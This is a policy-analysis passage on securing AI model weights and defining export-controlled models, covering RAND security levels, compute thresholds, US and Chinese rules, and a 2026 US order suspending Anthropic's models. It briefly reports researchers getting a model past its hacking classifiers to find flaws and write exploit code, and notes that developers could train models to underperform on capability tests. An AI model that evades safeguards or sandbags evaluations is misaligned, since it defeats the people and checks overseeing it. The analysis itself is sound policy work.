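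DeepMind's distinction is sensible, but it holds only if a thief can't easily rebuild the workflows, and a large laboratory probably could. Guarding each new model still works reasonably well after an occasional leak if research models make their users only slightly faster. But if they make research many times faster, the leader could lose most of its advantage through one early leak.

### What a thief with few chips can do

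A thief may have enough chips to run a stolen model but not enough to run it at scale. Some tasks need very long reasoning or thousands of attempts. Suppose a job takes 100,000 chips one hour and divides evenly among them. A thief with 16 such chips would need 6,250 hours, or more than eight months. If an equivalent model becomes freely available after seven months, the copy loses most of its value before the job is finished.

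Barnett suggests, more tentatively, that dangerous uses of this kind may be feasible only on large clusters, which governments could monitor. Pilz and colleagues add that large investors can use their extra chips for defence by running more or faster copies of a model. This could help even if an attacker's model is nearly as good as theirs.

This limit doesn't help much in the following cases:

- **The thief needs only a few answers.** At the $24 or so per software exploit that Scher cited, a small group could afford many.
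- **The thief is a state.** Using 100,000 H100 chips would take less than 4% of China's total compute, on ChinaTalk's estimate.
- **The thief can rent chips.** A group that owns 16 can hire more for a few weeks, as long as cloud companies don't notice or object.
- **A smaller model is good enough.** The thief can distil the copy into a model that does one thing well and costs much less to run.

A shortage of chips therefore matters most for a small group that wants to use a stolen model for large-scale research. It offers little protection against a group that wants a few exploits, or against a rival state.

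### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on what it would take to protect a frontier model from different kinds of thief. They interviewed more than 30 experts from government, security companies and AI laboratories, then defined five levels of security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
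|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output and four independent layers |
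| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use and eight independent layers |

The definitions are less absolute than they look in the table. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely" stop the attackers in its row, and an SL5 system as one that could plausibly be claimed to stop those in its own. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could significantly hinder the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time.

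Later assessments show little progress towards it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Both are outside judgements, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details that would confirm or refute them.

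Companies' stated plans have also mostly stopped short of SL5. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that only Anthropic had said it wanted to protect weights against states, in an earlier version of its policy, and doubts that the company was on track to do so in time. DeepMind's plans went only as far as SL4, which its framework recommends for models that can automate AI research, but the framework says that the whole frontier field must adopt that level.

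### Years of building for months of protection

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, argues that the United States would still be years away from protecting AI systems against hostile states, even if its security depended on doing so tomorrow. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable attackers. New sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The forum post estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out 43 security controls, aims for 2028 or 2029.

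If such a site takes three years to build, five successive seven-month leads will have expired by the time it opens. The investment therefore makes sense only as protection for a long series of future models. For example, a $30 billion site that protected three new models a year for five years would cost $2 billion per model.

Whether the $2 billion is worth spending depends on the rival and on what the models can do. Against a large state laboratory, it would buy at most about seven months before the laboratory had an equivalent model, and less if the thief would not have got a copy right away. That delay could still be worth the money if the model greatly speeds up AI research or is a serious weapon, but the spending is hard to justify if the model is only somewhat better than what the rival already has.

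Strong security can also shorten the lead it is meant to protect. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, with no direct network connection between them. Larger transfers between sites must go on encrypted physical media. This complicates training one model across several sites, which the standard lists as a key open question. If isolation delayed each new model by two months, the developer's lead would shrink by two months even if no one stole the weights.

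A company that accepts these delays alone may also fall behind domestic competitors with weaker security, and thieves can then steal their weights instead. This is a good reason for DeepMind's condition that the whole field adopt SL4 together.

Nevo suggests partly avoiding the long building times by starting with small, highly secure sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. A developer who discovered after training that a model was dangerous could move it there in an emergency. This would reduce the risk from then on, but it wouldn't help if someone had copied the weights during training or testing.

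### Are secret methods worth more than weights?

Stolen weights let a rival use one model, whereas a stolen training method could improve every model the rival trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call this benefit of a stolen method a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models to give answers that people prefer. A rival who had stolen the technique before researchers published it could have made any language model it trained much more useful, though the theft wouldn't have given it a model.

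The shelf-life formula gives a rough idea of what a method is worth. Suppose a secret method cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold, and catch-up progress is tenfold a year. With a constant budget, the method saves

12 × ln 3 / ln 10 ≈ 5.7 months

on each model the rival wants to match, until the rival would have found the method anyway. A large laboratory with an eight-month wait would need less than three. Stealing the weights on the day of completion would save the whole eight months, but only for that one model.

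For a small group, by contrast, the same method would cut a three-year wait to about two and a half years, and the group would still need enough compute, data and skill to use it. With the weights, it could start using the model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the value of a stolen method depends on the thief's ability to use it, though a group that can't use it might sell it to someone who can. They also point out that some methods for improving finished models are cheap enough for even a small team to apply to an open-weight model.

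A method may not stay secret any longer than a model stays ahead of its competitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain valuable for years. OpenAI's competitors produced their own reasoning models within months of o1. Guarding a method achieves little if others are about to discover it, and its owner may not know how close they are.

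Methods are also much harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and restrict how software reads them, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and some are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments so that few people know everything. At the highest level, this would mean banning remote work on the protected methods, restricting travel and possibly housing staff on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules could slow the leading developer considerably.

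Methods are therefore plausibly worth more than weights to a rival with plenty of chips and good engineers, especially if the method saves a lot of compute and would otherwise stay secret for years. This is usually not true for a small group. Even a developer who worries mainly about large rivals needs to secure its weights, because they can reveal some of its methods. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat secure weights as the starting point and then add protection for methods.

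## How legal definitions of controlled weights go out of date

Governments have mostly used training compute to define which model weights a law controls, usually with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to ChinaTalk (2026), this threshold appeared in a US executive order in 2023, then in a US export rule and a Californian law, and now in a Chinese draft. A compute threshold is convenient because developers set a compute budget before training, so they know early whether the law will apply. But a given amount of compute corresponds to a given level of ability only while training methods stay the same.

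### Two ways a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a law covers every model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains model A with exactly that much. If the compute needed to match A falls tenfold a year, then a year later another developer can train an equally capable model B with 10^25 FLOP. The law doesn't cover B, so B's developer can send its weights anywhere. The law still covers A, even though there is no benefit in keeping A from a rival who can get B.

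Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's updated R1 came out between February and May 2025 and were similarly capable. Probably only Grok 3 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a threshold at that level would have covered it alone. The compute figures are rough, but even if they were off by a factor of two, the threshold would still have separated models of similar ability.

Amending the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because different purposes require opposite changes. The threshold has to fall as methods improve to keep covering models with the same ability, but it has to rise to cover only the leading models, whose training runs have grown about fivefold a year.

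| Years after the law | Threshold that keeps covering the same ability | Threshold that covers only the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

A falling threshold also covers more and more harmless models. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B but not the newer and better Qwen3-30B-A3B.

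A law could allow for progress in training efficiency by counting a newer model's operations at a higher rate. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, one operation in the second year would count as ten from the first. But if the true rate could be 5-fold or 20-fold, the right multiplier after two years could be 25 or 400. A developer whose licence depended on the multiplier would have good reason to challenge it.

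### The American rule of January 2025

The most detailed attempt at a definition so far is in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. The rule created an entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would normally have refused unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of 18 listed allies. The rule also applied to foreign developers who trained such models on chips made with American technology. It did not add restrictions on access to models through a programming interface.

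BIS gave two main reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Models trained with fewer were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would be ineffective. Technical experts across the government also agreed that the next generation, trained with about that many, would make it significantly easier to threaten national security.

BIS justified using compute as a measure by citing a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". That condition weakens the justification because the consensus supports comparing models trained by similar methods at about the same time, whereas an export threshold compares models from different years. BIS did say that better measures might become available and that it would consider them.

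The rule exempted all published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now".

BIS also included a floating threshold, a legal cut-off that rises as open-weight models improve. Closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model would not have needed a licence, because there is no reason to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded. This would have removed controls on the old models that a fixed threshold keeps covering. Open-weight models have recently matched leading closed ones after roughly four to eight months, so most closed models would have left the control list within a year.

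However, the technical note to ECCN 4E091 words the exemption differently. It releases any model trained with fewer operations than are "needed" to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. That number falls as training methods improve. By May 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had shown that reaching roughly Grok 3's level of ability took no more than about 4 × 10^24 operations. Grok 3 had taken far more, so on a literal reading it would have stayed controlled even after a better model was published. Read literally, the exemption also has no effect when the number needed is below 10^26, because the rule doesn't cover models trained with so few operations.

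BIS could have corrected this through guidance, which the rule provided for. An exporter could classify its own model, relying on BIS's published guidance or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The exporter could also ask BIS for a ruling. Self-classification is quick, but it leaves the first judgement to a company that wants to export.

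BIS counted fine-tuning and other later training towards a model's total training operations, so a closed model could cross the threshold after its first training run. But to avoid controlling everyone who adapts an open model, it allowed up to 2 × 10^25 operations of additional training on published weights, or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

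An allowance of 10^26 operations for further training of a published model is generous. The largest Chinese training runs use about that much in total, and post-training can add a lot of ability with far less. If matching the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a company could train that model for another 10^26, keep the improved weights private and export them without a licence.

Developers could also get around the threshold through distillation, by training a small model on a controlled model's answers. They could export the small model if its own training stayed under 10^26 operations. The definition excludes the collection and curation of training data, and this exclusion arguably covers the computation the controlled model uses to write its answers.

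In the same rule, BIS limited the chips that approved data-centre companies could install outside the allied countries. The limit, measured in computing power, rose every quarter, from 633 million units in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep the companies about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models, and it planned to review the limits for later years annually. The chip limit would have grown eightfold in two years, while the threshold for weights stayed at 10^26.

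None of this was tested in practice. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May. Shortly before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. ChinaTalk therefore dates the rescission to May 2025, while the National Law Review dates the formal rescission to November 2026. For about a year and a half in between, ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations but had no practical effect.

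### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The commerce ministry is known as MOFCOM. The announcement itself, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), leaves the technical tests to an annex. According to ChinaTalk, which went through the draft in detail, exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

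- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least two trillion parameters, which are essentially the model's weights
- a "global leading" level of capability, meaning a place in the world's top ten

Press accounts combine the tests differently. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the restricted models as those trained on "important data" that also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Important data is a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or public safety if leaked. By this description, a huge model trained only on ordinary data could still be exported.

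The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the draft as ChinaTalk does. According to its *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a model is controlled if it meets any one of the compute, size or capability conditions. Training on important data is a separate ground for control, and its exceptions don't exempt a model from the other tests. Two close readings that agree are better evidence than a news summary, so meeting any one test is very probably enough.

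The compute test currently covers no model that China has released. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Chinese developers double their largest runs each year, they will reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over two years. By then, training a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models might take less than 10^24 FLOP.

The size test covers more models, though only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 meet it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. It works well for China because many laboratories there build mixture-of-experts models, which take less compute to train than their size suggests. But ChinaTalk points out that developers could keep their models just under two trillion parameters. Models of that size will also soon be ordinary. Alibaba said in September that it plans models with five to ten trillion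 parameters.

The ranking test is by far the broadest. A model could qualify by overall performance, skill in a particular field, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A model might be in the top ten on one list and far outside it on another. The usage criterion could also cover popular but weak models. Chinese models led the world in weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, for 29 weeks in a row up to mid-November, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Some of them are probably in the top ten for usage because they are cheap.

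The controlled technology includes finished weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs, and methods for training and running models more efficiently. If a model meets one of the tests, its developer would need a licence to export the methods behind it as well.

But the draft has large exemptions. It does not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. A developer who wants to publish new weights would get an automatic licence more or less on application, according to the ministry's answers to journalists in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Selling access through a programming interface or an app is not a controlled export either. The rules would therefore mainly affect private transfers, such as selling weights to a foreign company or installing a model on a foreign customer's servers.

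The comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the changes as a draft, so none of the three tests had become a licence requirement. The only rule in force was a temporary one that began on 16 October. It requires exporters to register planned and ongoing transfers of the listed technologies with the ministry until the revised catalogue takes effect.

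Developers have continued to publish model weights in the meantime. On 21 November, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The newspaper called it the largest open model in the world, so it almost certainly has more than two trillion parameters. The article treats the release as a national achievement, so Beijing probably does not intend to use the size test against open models, at least for now.

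The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue promptly once they are no longer advanced. It has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, but its promise includes no timetable or formula. Unlike ECCN 4E091, the draft would not automatically lift controls on an old closed model when somebody publishes a better one.

### Comparing the definitions

| Definition | Who moves the line | How quickly | How a developer can avoid it | How it fails with age |
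|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | An agency or legislature | Only by amendment | Train more efficiently or distil | Misses cheap equivalents and keeps old models |
| Floating, tied to published models | Anyone who publishes a strong model, once evaluators confirm it | With each major release | Publish a slightly stronger model than the one it wants to export | Covers almost nothing if open models reach the frontier |
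| Ranking | The organisations that run rankings | With each major release | Stay out of the rankings | Always covers the top few, dangerous or not |
| Capability test | A testing agency | As fast as it can test models and replace tests | Make the model underperform | Covers everything once all new models pass |

A fixed threshold is the easiest legal definition to apply, but it also goes out of date the fastest. It works best for about a year after officials set it, while the largest training runs still produce the most capable models.

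A floating threshold is better for deciding when to stop controlling a model. Its main weakness is its dependence on benchmarks, because a published model tuned to well-known tests could cause controls on closed models to end too early. An average score can also hide a gap in the ability that matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking in CAISI's tests, although the two models were about level overall in DeepSeek's own results. If officials had accepted DeepSeek's tests and its next model had done slightly better on them, controls on Claude's weights could have ended while no published model could match its hacking ability.

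Tying the threshold to published models also gives rivals some control over the law. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a strong model, the threshold rises and American companies can export more of their own weights. The threshold doesn't change if the laboratory keeps an equally good model private, even though controlling the American weights no longer keeps that ability from China. Such a threshold therefore better reflects how long controls stay useful against small groups, who depend on downloads, than against a large state-backed laboratory.

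A legal definition based on rankings, such as the world's ten best models, stays current without anyone amending the law, but it measures only relative position. If the tenth-best model is better than last year's best, the eleventh may be extremely dangerous and still be free to export. In a year of little progress, the top ten may include models that add nothing to what rivals already have. Companies also can't plan around a ranking, because a competitor's release the week before may change whether they need a licence.

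A capability test tracks the danger most closely, because it covers any model that can do the dangerous thing, however little compute it took to train. China's draft contains some definitions of this kind. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, restrict technology for finding software flaws, and judge agents partly by how deeply and successfully they carry out tasks. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also arose from a worry about hacking, but it named two models, and naming models works only for those that officials already know about.

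Testing is slower than counting operations, and its results are easier to dispute. They depend on how much computation the tester allows per answer and which tools the model can use, and a developer could train a model to fail the test. Officials can still use training compute to choose which models to test, if they set the threshold low enough and lower it as methods improve, because a model flagged by mistake would only have to be tested, rather than banned from export.

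Even a perfect capability test doesn't show whether a control still works, since an equally dangerous model may already be free to download. A sound definition therefore needs to bring models under control based on a capability test and remove them based on a comparison with what rivals already have. ECCN 4E091 had a reasonable version of the comparison but only a crude substitute for the capability test.

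### Forty years of computer thresholds

American export controls on powerful computers faced the same problem for decades. In the 1990s, officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain limit. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India, that limit was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. It rose to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002.

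The threshold rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Presidents kept raising it because ordinary business computers kept reaching it, and requiring licences for machines that anyone could buy mostly hurt American manufacturers.

The reasoning for setting control thresholds by computer speed came from *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that controls can't work below a certain speed, because computers in that range are so common, cheap and easy to move or upgrade that a government can't keep them from a determined buyer. A sensible threshold has to be above that speed but below the speed that important military work requires. If the lowest controllable speed rises above what that work requires, no threshold makes sense.

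BIS used the same reasoning when it argued that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had already spread too widely to control. Controls on weights can work only above roughly the ability of the best published model, and the floating threshold was an attempt to keep up with that level automatically.

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, criticized how presidents applied the idea. In 1998, they found that the government had relied on the Stanford study even though it lacked good evidence that the computers in question were uncontrollable and hadn't assessed how countries of concern might use them militarily. In 2002, they found that the case for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS was also incomplete. Officials could show that computers were becoming widely available, but they had done much less to find out what harm the faster machines might do.

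A floating threshold for weights could lead to the same mistake. A model's free availability is a good reason to stop controlling equivalent models, but it doesn't make their abilities harmless, and governments still have to prepare for people to use them.

In December 2000, the auditors concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. The controls applied to individual machines, but a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that was faster than the limit allowed. In 2006, the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance.

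Clusters weakened computer controls by giving buyers the same ability through something outside the legal definition, and cheaper training weakens weight controls in the same way. But MTOPS measured what a computer could do, so a machine rated at 7,000 was about as fast in 2002 as in 1996. Training compute measures only what went into a model, and the same amount produces a much more capable model each year. A compute threshold for weights should therefore go out of date considerably faster than the computer thresholds did.

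Encryption controls went out of date in a similar way. In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. By 1997, a graduate student could break a 40-bit key in a few hours with a network of university computers. The US government raised the limit to 56 bits, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling stronger products. In January 2000, the government largely stopped limiting key length for commercial software and let developers publish encryption source code after notifying it.

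### When many states have to agree

Updates take time even within one country. In 1997, Congress required the president to wait 180 days before raising the speed above which exporters had to give notice of computer sales to countries such as China, and in 2000 it cut the wait to 60 days. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold would be about three times too high after a 180-day wait, not counting the time officials need to prepare the change.

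International agreements are usually slower to change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, updates its lists about once a year, by consensus. Each member then has to change its own rules. Members agreed on the measure of computer performance that replaced MTOPS in December 2005, and the United States issued its rule the following April. A four-month delay was tolerable for computers, but the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves in about that time.

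Wassenaar updates its control lists by consensus, so any member can block a change. Russia is a member, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the members found it much harder to agree on new controls. The United States and several allies responded by adopting matching national rules outside the arrangement, including controls on quantum computers in 2024. These rules were faster to adopt, but they bound only the states that already agreed. China isn't a member of Wassenaar.

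States will disagree about how to define controlled weights partly because each update to the definition changes who may export them. A country with the largest closed models gains from a threshold that rises quickly, while a country that fears the spread of those models may prefer one that falls. With a floating threshold, states would also have to agree on who runs the tests, and a state could keep its best results secret. A fixed number is the easiest definition to agree on because it avoids most of these arguments, though it would probably be the hardest to change later.

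States can avoid repeated negotiations by agreeing at the start on a rule for changing the threshold. They could adopt a timetable, as BIS did for chips, or let a technical body move the threshold within set limits, as in a proposed treaty whose compute limit can fall over time. A timetable needs no further consent, but it relies on a guess about the rate of progress. If it assumes fivefold progress a year and the true rate is tenfold, the threshold will be four times too high after two years. A technical body can correct such errors if governments accept its decisions even when those decisions go against them.

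## Which states and firms gain from the delay

The developer of a guarded model and the developer's government gain most while nobody else can match the model, because they decide who may use it and on what terms. Once an equivalent exists, much of the benefit passes to customers and to states that could never have trained the model, especially if anyone can download the equivalent. The leader then keeps an advantage only where its newer models are better in ways that have commercial or strategic value.

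| | While the control lasts | After an equivalent appears |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Is the only seller of the ability | Has to rely on its newer models |
| Its government | Can decide which foreigners get the ability | Keeps that power only over newer models |
| Rival state with a lot of compute | Waits, probably for 6 to 13 months | Can use, sell or publish its own version |
| State with little compute | Can rent the model if the holder allows it | Can choose a supplier or download a model |
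| Smaller firms | Pay the leader's price | Can adapt a cheaper model |
| Open-weight developers | Never face a free copy of the best closed model | Win customers for whom their model is good enough |

A company that sells access to its model already has good reason to keep the weights private, so a legal duty to do so helps the leading developer less than readers might infer from the table. The duty mainly stops that developer from installing its model on foreign customers' own servers, and makes less careful competitors protect their weights too. Open-weight developers gain from controls on other developers' weights, but they would lose their whole business model if the controls also banned publication.

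### When customers still pay for the best model

Because of the performance effect, a leader that keeps spending will usually have something better by the time a rival matches its old model. Whether customers care depends on the task. Suppose the leader's model costs $1 more per task than a follower's, and each failure costs the customer V dollars. The better model is worth buying if

V × (leader's success rate − follower's success rate) > 1

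| Task | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Leader is worth the extra $1 if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 20% | $5 |
| Fairly easy | 95% | 90% | $20 |
| Near the ceiling | 99.5% | 99% | $200 |

The leader's gain can vary even if the follower is always the same number of months behind. Near the ceiling of useful performance, the leading firm keeps only customers for whom errors are expensive, such as a bank that checks payments, and loses routine work to the cheapest supplier. A contest between two states may have no such ceiling, because each side needs to beat the other's model.

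Some spending data suggest that many American businesses are already near such a ceiling. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, so they paid about twice as much per token for it as for Anthropic's other models. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one will do.

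That may be right, but Fable 5's low share could partly reflect reduced access over the summer. The government's order had taken it offline for most of June, and from 8 July subscribers to several of Anthropic's plans had to pay for it with separate credits.

Nolan's article gives two examples from legal technology. Thomson Reuters moved some document-review work from Claude to a model it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey built a legal model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and claims that it beats both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Neither company had to train a large model from scratch. Firms like these gain most when a capability spreads, because they own specialised data and can use it to adapt whichever base model is cheapest.

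Developers of open-weight models gain users more easily than profits. Nolan cites reports that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, but still lost 715 million. Moonshot was asking American cloud companies for up to 30% of what they earn from hosting Kimi K3.

### The order of June 2026

The clearest case of a government deciding who may have a leading model began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen institutions use Anthropic's strongest models to find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

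Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the classifiers and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June, which it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

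Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said in the later post that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, controls could no longer keep the ability described in Amazon's report from Chinese developers, because at least one already had it. But officials may have feared a broader jailbreak that gave users access to everything Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic said that nobody had found one for Fable 5, though it thought someone probably would eventually.

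The government has published little of its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Reddie notes that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the first organisations to regain access were American, so a foreign engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again before allied governments could.

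The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions in July, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

### Control over access as well as weights

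The order went much further than a control on weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The order also treated remote use of the model as a kind of export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.

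American rules count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights. The government could reply that enough answers let a rival distil the model. The essay's counterexample is object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code, yet the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as an export.

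Distillation is still the best security reason for controlling access. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total. If the accusation is true, a short period of access helped a rival more than any known theft of weights. But Kratsios also said Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection, so a rule about users' nationality might not have stopped it.

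Whom a control burdens also depends on whether it covers weights or access. If a law covers only weights, a hospital in Lyon can still use the model over the internet, and the law mainly affects customers who need to run the model on their own machines. An access control takes the model away from the hospital as well. Most of the complaints in June were about lost access, so they are little help in judging how a weights-only control would affect users. However, a government can cut off access this way only if the weights are closed, and the United States could not have switched off a model that the hospital had already downloaded.

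### Effects on foreign customers and Chinese models

The immediate damage to foreign businesses was probably small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) notes that the models were only days old, so few if any European companies could have built their business on them. But Legion, a legal-technology firm with staff in Canada, sued the government and claimed that losing Fable 5 had significantly harmed its work. No published figures show how many foreign customers left Anthropic or reduced their spending because of the order.

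At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Macron of France called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous, WOKV reported. The German broadcaster DW reported that the British government asked for an exemption and Washington refused. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the order as a further boost to Europe's efforts to depend less on American technology.

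Many people predicted that customers would turn to China. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who expected the order to "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose by more than 30% on the following Monday, but Z.ai was also releasing a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which gave investors another reason to buy. The rise also reflects expected demand, so it doesn't show that customers actually switched.

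The closest thing to a measurement comes from OpenRouter, where developers can easily switch between models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tallies each model developer's weekly share of the tokens that users sent. The last column below gives the combined share of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai's GLM models | Five Chinese developers together |
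|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The post's own numbers cast doubt on its conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's share fell three percentage points, but from a week in which the launch of Fable 5 had raised it. Total traffic was also growing, and Anthropic handled about a trillion more tokens in the last week of June than in the first. The five Chinese developers' combined share barely changed, which suggests that GLM gained largely at the expense of other Chinese models.

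The daily figures support the same conclusion. Before the order, developers sent Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, about 63 billion tokens a day. In the three days after it, they sent between 36 and 50 billion a day. Traffic jumped to 231 billion only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. If the shutdown alone had sent people looking for a Chinese substitute, some should have arrived sooner, though two of those three days were a weekend.

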